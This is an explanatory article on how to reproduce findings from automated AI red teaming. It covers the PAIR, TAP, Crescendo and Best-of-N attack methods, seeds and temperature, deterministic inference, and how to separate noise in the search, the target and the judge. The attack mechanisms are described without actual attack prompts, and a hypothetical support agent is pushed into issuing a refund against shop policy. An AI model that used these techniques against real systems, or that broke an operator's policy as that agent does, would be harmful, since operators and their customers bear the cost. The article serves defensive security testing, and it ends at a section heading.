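# Reproducibility of stochastic and adaptive attack generation in AI security testing

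## How automated attack generation works and what reproducing a finding means

Automated red teaming uses software to attack an AI system with its owner's permission, so that the owner learns of failures before a hostile user does. The system under attack, called the target, is a language model or an application built around one, including its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), its filters and any tools it can call. Some tests send the target a fixed list of prompts. Others generate attacks as they run, either by randomly changing a prompt or by having a second language model write new ones. Generated attacks find failures that fixed lists miss, but chance affects both the attacks generated and the target's answers, so a failure seen in one run may be absent from the next even if the target hasn't changed.

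In a typical set-up, an attacker model writes attacks and revises them based on the target's replies. A judge, which may be another model, a trained classifier or a plain rule, decides whether each reply counts as a failure. NVISO's *An introduction to automated LLM red teaming* gives a small example. The security firm built a deliberately weak chatbot with three tools, two of them off limits to ordinary users, and attacked it with the testing tool Promptfoo. The judge passed the chatbot on 93% of the tests. A manual review found a failure the judge had missed, which lowered the figure to 87%. A second run against the same, unchanged chatbot added a strategy that rewrites failed attacks, and the figure fell to 73%.

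Testers usually report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of test goals on which an attack succeeds. The rate means little without the budget, which is the number of attempts, turns or model calls allowed per goal. In *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) ran the Crescendo attack ten times on each of 50 harmful requests to GPT-4. The ASR averaged 56.2% across runs, but it rises to 98% if a request counts as broken when any of its ten runs succeeded.

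The choice of judge can also change the measured attack success rate. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) compared six candidate judges with the majority vote of three human experts on 100 prompt-reply pairs. GPT-4 missed 7% of the successful attacks and raised false alarms on 16% of the unsuccessful ones. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, missed 47% and raised false alarms on 7%. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) recommends that testers report the judge's version and prompt, the exact set of test requests, and the variation across complete repeated runs. It also recommends that, where possible, the final judge be separate from the one that guides the attack.

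### One search, step by step

Suppose an online shop has a support agent, a language model that chats with customers and can call a refund tool. The shop's policy forbids a refund unless the customer supplies an order number, and a tester wants to know whether a persistent customer can get around the rule. Researchers run tests of this kind. In *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025) built a system that attacks customer-service agents bound by rules on, for example, refunds and cancellations. In *TACT-Bench*, Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues (2026) set a simulated customer against a retail agent with 33 tools. The simulated customer cannot see the retailer's policy and adapts to the agent's replies. The researchers detect failures mainly from the agent's tool calls and the final state of the database.

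For the fictional shop, one search runs as follows.

1. The tester gives the attacker model a goal (obtain a refund without an order number), a customer to play and a budget of ten turns.
2. The attacker model writes an opening message.
3. The agent replies, and may call the refund tool.
4. The judge gives a verdict. Here a rule is enough: the attack has succeeded if the tool log shows a refund and the conversation contains no order number.
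5. After a failed attempt, the attacker model receives the agent's reply and the verdict, and writes its next message in the light of both.
6. The loop stops at the first success or when the ten turns run out.

The agent issues the refund on the sixth turn. The tester now has a finding, meaning a successful attack and the record of how it happened. Understanding the failure does not require the wording of the six messages, and *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) advises against publishing exact attack prompts. It recommends giving developers a description of the failure mechanism instead. In this case, the refund tool accepts a request with no order number, so only the agent's judgement enforces the policy. NVISO's chatbot had the same kind of gap.

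An attack is adaptive when its next step depends on the target's replies so far. In the refund search, every message after the first is adaptive. If the agent had worded its third reply differently, the fourth message would probably have changed too, and the refund might have come on turn four or not at all.

### Families of attack generation

Methods differ in how much use they make of the target's replies, and that largely settles where chance enters.

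A fixed attack list uses the same prompts on every run, so only the target's reply and the judge's verdict can vary. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) ran two static attacks alongside their searches, and the static attacks came out byte-for-byte identical in every repetition.

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Best-of-N attack, which makes random changes to a harmful request, such as scrambled letters or odd capitals. It sends one variant after another until the judge reports a success or the budget runs out. Each variant is drawn at random regardless of the target's earlier replies, which are used only to decide when to stop. Large budgets make up for this lack of direction. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a single unaltered request succeeded for 0.6% of goals, 100 variants for 41% and 10,000 variants for 78%.

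Iterative rewriting replaces the random changes with an attacker model. The standard example is PAIR, from Chao and colleagues. It follows the loop above, except that the target sees each candidate prompt in a fresh conversation while the attacker model keeps the whole history of prompts, replies and scores. PAIR usually runs 30 parallel streams of three rounds each, or at most 90 prompts per goal. Chao and colleagues set the target's temperature, which controls how random its choice of words is, to 0. They set the attacker model's to 1 to encourage variety, which means that much of the variation between PAIR runs is intended.

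*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) presents TAP, which turns PAIR's single line of revisions into a tree. Newer methods, such as the one in *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026), still build on it. In each round, the attacker model writes four revisions of every surviving prompt, and an evaluator model discards those that have drifted from the goal. The target answers the rest, and the ten highest-scoring prompts go through to the next round. Ten rounds allow at most 400 prompts, though the mean against GPT-4o was about 16. Judge errors matter more here than with a fixed list of prompts, because a score that is slightly too low can remove a branch that would have led to a success. When Mehrotra and colleagues reran PAIR for comparison, their success rates differed from the published ones. They suggested that randomness in the attacker model or changes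 over time in the target or judge models might explain the difference.

Multi-turn escalation depends more on the target's replies than the other methods do. Crescendo opens with a harmless question related to the goal, and the attacker model then builds each message on the target's last answer. If the target refuses, the software deletes the refused exchange from the target's history and tries another wording. Because the target's answers are partly random, a small difference early on can change the rest of the conversation. Crescendo is still used as a baseline. In tests by Hashemi Rad and colleagues, it caused failures in 12% to 29% of retail tasks, depending on which of six models was used as the agent.

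The name of an attack method doesn't reliably indicate how adaptive a given test was. The experiments in *PsychoPass* (2026) used the Crescendo implementation in Microsoft's PyRIT toolkit, in which the attacker model writes every turn afresh, and allowed eight turns and two withdrawn exchanges. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) also reports results for "Crescendo", but its version is close to a fixed list, because it takes the escalating turns from a prepared bank and permits at most two substitutions per prompt.

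### Three meanings of "reproduce"

A tester who says that a finding reproduces may mean any of three things:

- Identical reply: the same text, sent to the same target, brings back the same reply character for character.
- Repeated failure: the same text causes the same failure at a similar rate, however the target words its reply. The measure is the repeat rate, the probability that one recorded attack succeeds on a single new attempt.
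- Rediscovery: a new search, writing new attacks, finds the same weakness.

Replaying an attack means sending a recorded attack again, which can test whether the system gives an identical reply or fails again. Only regeneration, which means running the search again, can test whether a finding is rediscovered. In *Agentic Security*, Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026) describe encountering this difference when two customers of their penetration-testing product reported that repeated scans of unchanged code gave different numbers of findings. Noumi and colleagues advise vendors to state plainly which kind of reproducibility they offer.

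Identical replies are hard to guarantee even from a model that always picks its most probable next word. Alotaibi and Ahmed sent 700 prompts a second time under that setting, and 6.3% of the replies differed because the computer had processed the prompts in different batches. The median differing pair matched for 448 characters before diverging. Such differences often don't matter for security. If the shop's agent apologises in new words but still issues the refund, the failure has recurred. An identical reply can also count as a failure in one run and a pass in the next, because the judge's verdict can change. Given the same prompt twice at temperature 0, Alotaibi and Ahmed's judge changed its verdict in 4.7% of pairs.

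Hughes and colleagues took prompts that had each succeeded once and sent each one 100 more times. At temperature 1, the prompts worked again on 46% of attempts against Claude 3.5 Sonnet but only 15% against Gemini 1.5 Pro. At temperature 0, the averages were similar, at 52% and 15%, but individual prompts tended to work either nearly every time or hardly ever. Selection probably explains some of the low rates, since a search that stops at its first success among thousands of tries will record many lucky hits. Conventional software faults are easier to reproduce. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026), one replay of an accepted crash report reproduced the crash about 89% of the time.

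The refund finding's repeat rate falls between the two chatbot figures. The tester resends the six recorded customer messages, in order, in each of 40 new conversations, and the agent issues the refund in 12 of them. The estimated repeat rate is therefore 30%, subject to the sampling error of 40 trials. In some of the other 28 conversations, the agent's early replies differ from those in the original conversation, so the later customer messages respond to things the agent never said.

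A recorded attack can work reliably when replayed even if new searches sometimes miss the weakness it exploits. In *MobileCybench* (2026), AI agents attacked each of 250 configurations twice, starting from scratch each time. They produced a working exploit on both attempts in 47 configurations and on only one attempt in 30. The scoring was deterministic, so the 30 split results came from differences in the search. In 42 of the 47 configurations where both attempts succeeded, both exploits traced to exactly the same software packages.

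Repeated runs can also rediscover the same weaknesses using different attack text. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, Erdem (2026) had four models each attack an unchanged server with three planted weaknesses 100 times. The number of runs that exploited all three ranged from 25 to 85 depending on the model. GPT-4o-mini exploited all three in 56 runs and used 98 distinct strategies across its 100 runs. Alotaibi and Ahmed found a similar pattern in independent searches against one undefended model. At most 2% of the attack texts matched, but the lists of goals on which the model failed had a correlation of 0.62, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Two gradings of identical replies had a correlation of 0.93, so most of the disagreement came from the search rather than the judge.

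A steady attack success rate (ASR) is limited evidence that repeated runs rediscovered the same findings, because different goals can succeed in each run and produce the same percentage. *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) reports three repetitions of each of six model-driven attack conditions with identical settings. The standard deviation of the ASR averaged 7.1 percentage points, and in one condition the ASR was 33.3% all three times. Even in that condition, a tester would have to compare the individual findings to know whether they recurred.

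That comparison requires a rule for what counts as the same weakness. Alotaibi and Ahmed matched results by goal, while *MobileCybench* matched them by software package, and a coarser rule will show more agreement. For example, two searches might obtain the shop's refund with quite different stories. A tester who defines the weakness as the missing check in the refund tool would count one weakness, while a tester who defines it as the agent's susceptibility to each story would count two.

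### Regression tests

A regression test is a test that a team reruns after each change to check whether a known failure has returned. In the simplest software case, the recorded input triggers the bug before the repair and not after it, so one run is enough to check the repair. But 28 of 40 replays of the refund conversation end without a refund even when the agent is unchanged, so a single replay without a refund is poor evidence that an attempted repair worked. Even a repair that brings the repeat rate to zero may only have made the agent resist those six messages. If the refund tool still accepts a request with no order number, a new search may find other messages that lead to a refund.

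## Fixing the models in place with seeds, snapshots and deterministic serving

A tester can remove some of the variation seen in the refund replays by controlling how the models run. A tester who has a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and runs it on their own machines can reproduce a reply character for character. Customers of the large commercial providers generally can't, and in late 2026 they have fewer controls than they had in 2023.

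### Temperature and seeds

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. Temperature sets how strongly the draw favours high scores. If token i has the score z(i) and the temperature is T, its probability is

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T), where the sum runs over every token j.

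Suppose the shop's agent has only two plausible next tokens, one that begins a refusal (score 2) and one that begins an agreement (score 1). The refusal token's probability is 88% at temperature 0.5, 73% at temperature 1 and 62% at temperature 2. At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software skips the draw and takes the highest-scoring token. Two related settings are top_k, which limits the draw to the k highest-scoring tokens, and top_p, which limits it to the smallest group of most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches p.

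A seed makes the draw repeatable. Software produces "random" numbers with a formula, and the seed is the formula's starting value, so the same seed gives the same sequence of numbers. If the agent refuses whenever the number falls below 0.73, a seed that produces 0.40 at this step makes it refuse every time. This works only if the probabilities also repeat exactly, because when the number is very close to 0.73, a change in the fourth decimal place of the refusal's probability can change the outcome.

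Randomness enters an attack search in several places, and each needs its own seed. Best-of-N's random changes come from ordinary code on the tester's machine, so the tester can seed them regardless of what the target's provider allows. The attacker model, the target and any model used as a judge also make their own random draws.

### Why replies vary at temperature 0

At temperature 0 there is no draw, so identical prompts ought to get identical replies. They often don't, because of rounding. Computers keep a limited number of significant digits and round off the rest. Imagine a computer that keeps three:

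- Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000. Adding another 4 gives 1,000 again.
- Adding the two 4s first gives 8. Adding 8 to 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

The same three numbers have produced two totals. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) gives a more extreme example, in which eight numbers with a true total of zero produced 102 different totals when added in 10,000 random orders.

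A model's scores come from very long sums, so they change slightly when the order of addition changes. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, found that when a model writes a reply, the order doesn't depend on which cores of the graphics processor (GPU) finish first, although this is a common explanation. One large matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on a GPU, gave exactly the same result each time.

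The order changes because of batching. A server processes requests that arrive at about the same time together. Each core can handle whole sums by itself when the batch is large, but with a small batch this would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and adds the parts at the end, which changes the rounding. The size of the batch depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment. The server would return the same replies if it received exactly the same set of requests, but no customer controls or sees the other requests. Servers built on processors other than GPUs have the same problem.

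Usually the most likely token leads by a wide margin, and a change in the last digit makes no difference. When two tokens are almost tied, it can change which one the model picks, and the model then continues from different text. Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 replies gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

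In a security test, the near-tie may be between refusing and complying. Longer replies and conversations with many turns contain more steps at which a near-tie can occur. Reasoning models add still more because they write out long reasoning before the visible reply.

### Deterministic serving and its cost

The fix is to add the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the GPU routines for the three operations in a model that involve long sums. The hardest was attention, the step in which the model draws on all the earlier text. Servers often split that text into more or fewer pieces depending on the load. The new routine fixes the size of each piece, so 1,000 tokens always become three pieces of 256 and one of 232. The order must also stay the same when the server has already processed and stored the start of a conversation, which matters for red teaming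 because attempts on a target usually begin with the same system prompt. With the new routines, all 1,000 replies to the Feynman question were identical.

The fix makes the server slower. On a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 with the first deterministic version and 42 after an improvement to the attention routine. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* describes a faster version for SGLang, an open-source program for running language models. It was about 34% slower than the ordinary mode on average, and 25% to 45% slower in most cases. LMSYS tested it with prompts of different lengths taken from the same long text and batched at random. In 50 trials, the ordinary mode gave as many as 18 different outputs at one prompt length, while the deterministic mode gave the same output every time for each length.

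Most test campaigns can accommodate a third more computing time. Adding that to all of a provider's traffic would be expensive, which may be why commercial services seldom promise identical replies. Support also varies by model. At its release, SGLang's deterministic mode didn't cover mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token, and it needed further work for models spread over more than two GPUs. A tester should check the current version before choosing an attacker model or judge that depends on this mode.

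SGLang's deterministic mode also accepts a seed for each request, so the same input and seed give the same output at any temperature. This is the more useful feature for attack generation because it keeps the randomness that methods such as PAIR rely on for variety. A tester who runs the attacker model, the target and the judge this way and also seeds the attack software can repeat an entire adaptive search and get the same attacks, replies and verdicts.

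For that repeatability, the tester has to keep the GPU, the software versions and the target the same. A different GPU or a new software version can change the rounding. If the shop's developer edits one line of the agent's system prompt, the agent may word its first reply differently, and an adaptive search will then generate a different sequence of attacks even with the same seed.

### What hosted models still allow

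Most products run on models that a provider hosts and customers reach through an API. Testers control which model they test mainly by choosing a snapshot, a fixed version that customers can request by name until the provider retires it. Older snapshot names include a date, as in claude-opus-4-5-20251101, but recent ones often don't. In October 2026, OpenAI's reference page *Create chat completion* listed GPT-5.5 under both a dated and an undated name but GPT-6 Astra only as gpt-6-astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives that name as the model's default snapshot. An undated name doesn't show whether the model behind it has changed, so testers should log the date of every request. Even when the snapshot is fixed, the provider can change the servers and their software.

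In November 2023, OpenAI introduced a seed setting and a "system fingerprint", a code returned with each reply that identifies the combination of weights, infrastructure and configuration that produced it. In *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023), OpenAI promised mostly identical replies when the seed, the request settings and the fingerprint all matched. But in the demonstration on the same page, five requests with the same seed, temperature 0 and the same fingerprint produced four different texts, though these resembled one another much more than five unseeded texts did. Microsoft warns in *Learn how to use reproducible output (preview)*, which covers OpenAI models on its cloud, that replies can vary even when the seed and fingerprint match, and that longer outputs are generally less repeatable.

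A changed fingerprint is therefore more informative than an unchanged one, which doesn't guarantee that a reply will repeat. If the fingerprint changes between requests with the same settings, a shift in the results may come from the provider's systems. The settings have to match because changing them also changes the fingerprint.

New test suites shouldn't depend on OpenAI's seed parameter, because its future is doubtful. The May 2026 version of OpenAI's *Create chat completion* described the seed as a beta feature that works on a best-effort basis and did not mention deprecation. But in *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users rather than OpenAI staff report that it is now deprecated in Chat Completions, the older of OpenAI's two main interfaces, and missing from the newer one, Responses. These reports matter most to people who test agents,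 because GPT-6 Astra can call tools only through Responses.

Testers are losing control of temperature as well. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a guide to the GPT-6 and GPT-6.1 models, tells developers to remove temperature and top_p from any request that uses reasoning. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol can't run without reasoning, so testers can't set their temperature at all. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can, but a tester who turns reasoning off to set the temperature may be testing a configuration that the product never uses. The same instruction covers log probabilities, which report how likely each token was. Without them, a tester can't see whether the model was far more likely to refuse than to agree, or almost equally likely to do either.

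As of May 2026, Anthropic warned in its API documentation that even temperature 0 would not make results fully deterministic. Starting with Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, its models accept only the default temperature, top_p and top_k. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the API version dated 21 October 2026 removes these three settings for every model, and a request that includes one returns an error. Anthropic recommends guiding the model through the prompt instead, but while prompting may change the style of the replies, it can't make them repeatable.

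Older Claude models still accept the settings through earlier versions of the API. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* still referred to requests that set a temperature for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Whether a test can use the settings also depends on its software library. Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Python library, released in August, dropped the three settings from its standard message calls, and version 2.0, released in October, uses the new API version by default. A routine library upgrade can therefore break a test that runs at temperature 0 on an older model.

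The control that remains on the newest models is effort, which determines how much a model reasons before it replies. It doesn't make replies repeatable, but it can change what a test measures. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, requests that leave effort unset run at medium, whereas on Claude Opus 5 they ran at high. A tester who leaves effort unset and changes only the model name therefore changes the effort too. Setting effort explicitly prevents this, but some difference remains because the newer model tends to reason more in each turn at the same setting.

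Safety classifiers can also affect results on hosted models. Claude Opus 5.5 runs with classifiers that can decline a request, and developers can choose to have another model answer declined requests. Attack text is likely to trigger these classifiers, whether it is sent to the target, the attacker model or the judge. If a product uses this fallback, the target's replies may come from two models, so testers should record which model wrote each reply.

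### Settings that never reach the model

Testers often use a gateway, a service that offers many companies' models through one interface. Gateways sometimes drop settings that a model doesn't support. For Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 5, OpenRouter silently ignores temperature, top_p and top_k, whereas Anthropic's own API returns an error for a non-default value. If a tester requests temperature 0 through OpenRouter, the log then records that value for replies that the model produced at its default setting.

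A gateway can also start applying a setting that it used to ignore. OpenRouter ignored the reasoning-effort setting for Claude 4.6 and newer models until 22 June 2026, when it began passing the setting on. The same test script, run in May and July, could therefore have tested the same model at two levels of effort, with nothing in the script or its log to show the difference.

Providers occasionally substitute settings too. When Anthropic withdrew the fast mode of Claude Opus 4.6 in June, requests for it ran at standard speed without an error, and only a field in the response showed the speed used. OpenAI warns that it may process a request in a different service tier from the one requested. Testers should save the settings reported in each response with the ones they sent.

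If the response doesn't report the temperature, the tester can look for signs of a dropped setting by sending one open-ended, harmless prompt 20 times at temperature 0 and comparing the openings. In the Feynman test, 1,000 replies had the same first 102 tokens. If the 20 replies differ within the first few words, something has probably dropped the setting. Matching openings are weaker evidence that the setting was applied, because some prompts have only one natural opening. Calling the provider directly is safer for any test whose settings matter.

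### What a tester can hold fixed

The table compares three kinds of access. The same limits apply whether the model is the target, the attacker model or the judge.

| | Self-hosted model | Hosted snapshot | Finished product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes, by keeping the files | Until retirement | Only if the tester controls the product |
| Temperature, top_p, top_k | Yes | On some older or non-reasoning models | Rarely |
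| Seed | Yes, with suitable software | Best effort at most | No |
| Effects of other users' traffic | Yes, with deterministic serving | No | No |
| Hardware and software versions | Yes | No, though a fingerprint may reveal a change | No |
| Reasoning effort | Yes, if the model has the setting | Usually, if set explicitly | Rarely |
| System prompt, filters and tools | Yes | The customer's own, but not the provider's filters | Only if the tester controls the product |
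| Data the tools read and change | Yes, by resetting it before each run | Yes, by resetting it before each run | Only with a test copy |

The tester seldom chooses the target but can usually choose the attacker model and the judge. Someone testing the shop's live chatbot from outside can't hold the target fixed, but can still run the other two models on their own machines with fixed weights and seeds. If the results later change, the tester can rule out a change in the attacker model or the judge as the cause.

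The best settings also depend on each model's role. Variation in the judge is measurement error, so it makes sense to remove as much of it as possible. The refund test's rule needs no temperature or seed. The attacker model should keep the temperature that its method calls for, with a recorded seed if the software allows one. The target should run with the settings that customers get. If the product runs at temperature 1, a failure rate measured at temperature 0 is for a different configuration.

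### Deterministic tests and failures under normal sampling

Deterministic tests miss some failures that customers will encounter. In the Feynman experiment, eight replies in 1,000 used the less common wording, whereas the deterministic server gave the same reply every time. If the rarer wording had been the start of an unauthorised refund, the deterministic server would never have revealed the failure. Temperature 0 has a similar effect, as in the nearly all-or-nothing replays by Hughes and colleagues, so a single prompt's result at that setting is weak evidence of its rate under normal sampling.

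Repeating a deterministic test doesn't raise the chance of seeing an attack succeed. Suppose an attack succeeds in 2% of conversations under normal sampling. In 100 independent conversations, the chance of seeing at least one success is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. If all 100 use the same seed on a deterministic server, the tester sees one conversation 100 times, and the chance is still 2%. If the attack fails in that conversation, a team could mistake the 100 identical passes for strong evidence that the agent is safe.

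Determinism helps with tasks that don't require an estimate of how often something happens. LMSYS recommends its deterministic mode mainly for two such tasks, debugging and reproducibility. Suppose the shop runs its agent on its own servers and repairs the refund tool so that it rejects requests without an order number, leaving the agent's instructions and the tool's description unchanged. With the original seed, the conversation follows the recorded path to the sixth turn, where the agent calls the tool again and the tool rejects the request. One run shows that the repair works on the path that used to fail. With ordinary sampling, most replays would never reach the tool call. If the developer had instead rewritten the agent's system prompt, the conversation would no longer follow the recorded path, and only repeated sampling could show whether refunds had become rarer.

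On a self-hosted model, a tester can get both a realistic refund rate and exact reruns. The tester runs the conversation at the product's normal temperature with 40 different seeds and records each seed. Because the seeds differ, the share of conversations that end in a refund estimates the rate customers would see. The tester can also rerun any of the 40 exactly, because the server is deterministic and the seeds are recorded.

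If a hosted model accepts neither a temperature nor a seed, the tester has to estimate rates from repeated conversations at the provider's default settings and investigate any failed conversation from its saved record.

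## Separating randomness in the search, the target and the judge

When two runs of the same test disagree, the search may have written different attacks, the target may have answered differently, or the judge may have given a different verdict. The remedy depends on the cause, because extra searches, extra replays and a steadier judge each reduce a different part of the variation. *AMT-X* (2026) reports three runs of a multi-turn attack system with identical settings, in which 66.7%, 69.0% and 78.6% of 42 attacks fully succeeded. It attributes the spread to the attacker and target models, but the judge may also have contributed, and totals alone can't separate the three sources.

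### The diagnostic procedure

A tester can locate the variation by repeating the test from three different points:

1. Judge again: take one saved reply per goal and ask the judge for two verdicts on it.
2. Replay: send the same attack twice, each time in a new conversation, and judge each reply once.
3. Search again: run the whole search on the same goals under several seeds, and judge one reply to the attack that each search produced.

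Each time, the tester counts the goals on which two verdicts differ. Suppose the online shop's tester has 100 goals, such as unauthorised refunds, invented discounts and other customers' addresses, and uses a language model as the judge. The results might look like this:

| Repeat | What stays the same | What can vary | Goals with different verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge again | Goal, attack, reply | Verdict | 3 |
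| Replay | Goal, attack | Reply, verdict | 12 |
| Search again | Goal | Attack, reply, verdict | 20 |

The judge accounts for three disagreements, the target for nine (12 − 3) and the search for eight (20 − 12). Subtraction works because two verdicts that are each "failure" with probability q differ with probability 2q(1 − q), which is twice the variance of a yes-or-no outcome, and the variances of nested stages add up. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) uses the same rule to separate the noise in a model's answers from the noise in the choice of questions. The counts also have sampling error, so 12 disagreements in 100 goals are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 7% to 20%.

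A search that stops at its first success may have succeeded by chance, so the tester should resend the final attack and use only the new replies in all three comparisons.

Repeated runs should differ only by chance. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, ran one attack on Llama 3.1 8B with small differences in prompt formatting, numerical precision and attack-text filtering. A careful researcher might have chosen any of these versions, but the attack success rate (ASR) ranged from 71% to 85%.

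Testers should also check that the repeats are independent. In an early version of their study, Alotaibi and Ahmed used the same random numbers for searches against different safeguards. Where a safeguard didn't affect the search, the software repeated the same search, so the results agreed. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) describes a similar mistake with the target. The researchers drew 100 replies to one prompt at temperature 0 with a fixed seed, so the replies differed only through batching. They then raised the temperature to 1 and reran the whole experiment.

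### Measuring agreement with phi

Researchers often summarise the agreement between two runs with a correlation called phi. Suppose two searches each succeed on 74 of 100 goals:

| | Search B succeeds | Search B fails |
|---|---|---|
| Search A succeeds | a = 67 | b = 7 |
| Search A fails | c = 7 | d = 19 |

φ = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

In this table, phi is (67 × 19 − 7 × 7) / (74 × 26), or 0.64. It would be 1 if the searches succeeded on exactly the same goals, and 0 if the result of one search did not help predict the result of the other. Raw agreement can be high by chance alone. These searches agree on 86 goals, but two searches that each succeeded on 74 goals picked at random would agree on about 62.

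Phi also depends on how often attacks succeed. If each search succeeds on only 15 goals and they share eight of those, the searches still disagree on 14 goals, but phi falls to 0.45. If they shared only four, phi would be 0.14. Phi cannot reach 1 when the searches succeed on different numbers of goals. If search A succeeds on 74 goals and search B on 60 of those 74, phi is 0.73. Testers should therefore report the four counts as well as phi.

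### A worked case: Alotaibi and Ahmed

Alotaibi and Ahmed's main search is a genetic algorithm that combines framing sentences from a fixed pool of 30 and keeps the combinations that make the target most likely to begin a compliant answer. A typical search evaluates 720 candidates per goal. They ran it three times on 100 harmful requests against Vicuna-7B with no safeguard. It succeeded on about 74% of goals, and the three pairs of runs had phi values of 0.658, 0.637 and 0.564, averaging 0.620.

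To isolate the judge, one study collected two separate sets of verdicts on the same saved replies and took the majority in each set. The average phi coefficient between the two was 0.926, and 1% to 8% of the verdicts differed, depending on the safeguard in place.

At a success rate of 74%, a phi of 0.620 means that two searches differ on about 15 goals in 100, and a phi of 0.926 means that two rounds of judging differ on about three. The target's contribution is less certain because Alotaibi and Ahmed didn't report how often the 6.3% of replies that changed on a rerun also received a different verdict. The search would account for less than half of the 15 disagreements only if roughly seven in ten of those changed replies also changed the verdict. That seems unlikely, so the search was probably the largest source of variation, and the researchers would have learned more from another search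 than from another round of judging.

The set-up favoured that result. The target ran without random sampling, and the majority votes suppressed much of the judge's noise. Vicuna-7B is also a small model from 2023 with weak safety training, and the attacks used only one turn. A current product that runs at its default temperature and holds long conversations could easily show more variation from the target. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested a target's variation without any search, by sending 876 harmful prompts to Llama 3.1 8B under 20 combinations of seed and temperature. The model's decision to refuse, partly comply or comply changed at least once for 32% of prompts. This figure grows with the number of repeats, so it isn't comparable with disagreement between two runs. It also depends on the judge, and was 27.3% with a different one.

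Alotaibi and Ahmed's other experiments show that phi can mislead. On Llama-2-7B, which refuses more often, the average phi between searches was only 0.304. But attacks succeeded on only about 15% of goals, so this phi means that searches disagreed on about 17 goals in 100, little more than on Vicuna. Against Vicuna, they also tried an attacker model that rewrites its own prompts. Its phi was similar, at 0.296, but it succeeded on 22% of goals, which implies disagreement on about 24 in 100. That search does seem less repeatable, but the reason may be its budget, which was a thirtieth as large, rather than the method.

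Two searches are too few to measure repeatability. On Llama-2, the three pairs of runs had phi values of 0.504, 0.237 and 0.171. Alotaibi and Ahmed had only the first value after two runs, and the third run overturned the conclusion they would have drawn from it. *Large Empirical Case Study* (2026) ran the same kind of search against GPT-4o-mini with five seeds, which produced between 0 and 16 findings per configuration. The researchers report that the average settled after three or four seeds, but this is weak support for stopping there, because each new seed has less weight in a running average, whatever the results.

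### Judge noise

Rerunning a judge on saved replies takes little compute, and how often the verdict changes varies widely between models. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, gave five judges the same records of agent behaviour three times at temperature 0. Two verdicts on the same record differed 0.7% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.1% for Gemini 3 Flash, 5.0% for DeepSeek-V3.2, 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 6.8% for GPT-5.4 mini. A more capable model isn't necessarily a more consistent judge, since GPT-5.6 Sol was by far the most capable of the five.

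*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) found a similar range when four judges compared pairs of answers for general quality ten times each. Claude Haiku 4.5 was again the most consistent, with 0.13% of verdict pairs differing on one benchmark, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 9.7% on another. These figures may be too low, because the service could have returned some stored verdicts instead of running the judge again. Earlier studies cited in *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found that judges repeat more than 95% of their verdicts at temperature 0 but as few as 70% at temperature 1.

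Judge noise affects individual findings more than totals. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Ayyagari's main judge, changed about 5% of its verdicts between runs, but the changes largely cancelled out and no model went from beating the baseline to losing to it. A security team can't rely on changes cancelling out, because it has to decide whether each finding is real. Noise in the scores can also redirect a search. Alotaibi and Ahmed's judge gave different verdicts in only 4.7% of 6,474 pairs of identical requests, but different underlying scores in 17.6%. A method such as TAP could therefore take a different path even when every verdict stays the same.

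Taking the majority of several verdicts makes the result steadier, but doesn't make it reliable on hard cases. Alotaibi and Ahmed's judge gave five verdicts on each reply. One of the researchers labelled 341 replies with split verdicts, without seeing the verdicts, and agreed with the majority on 56% of them, no better than chance. Agreement was 79% on a sample of unanimous replies. When the same researcher later relabelled a subset, 93% of the labels matched the originals. Split votes are therefore a good way to choose replies for human review.

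The judge's instructions need to stay fixed as well. Weng and colleagues reworded their safety policy without changing its meaning. Moving the exceptions to the start raised DeepSeek-V3.2's rate of changed verdicts to 9.1 percentage points above its ordinary noise. Tidying up a judge's prompt between two test runs could therefore create a difference that looks like a change in the target.

### Missing verdicts and consistent errors

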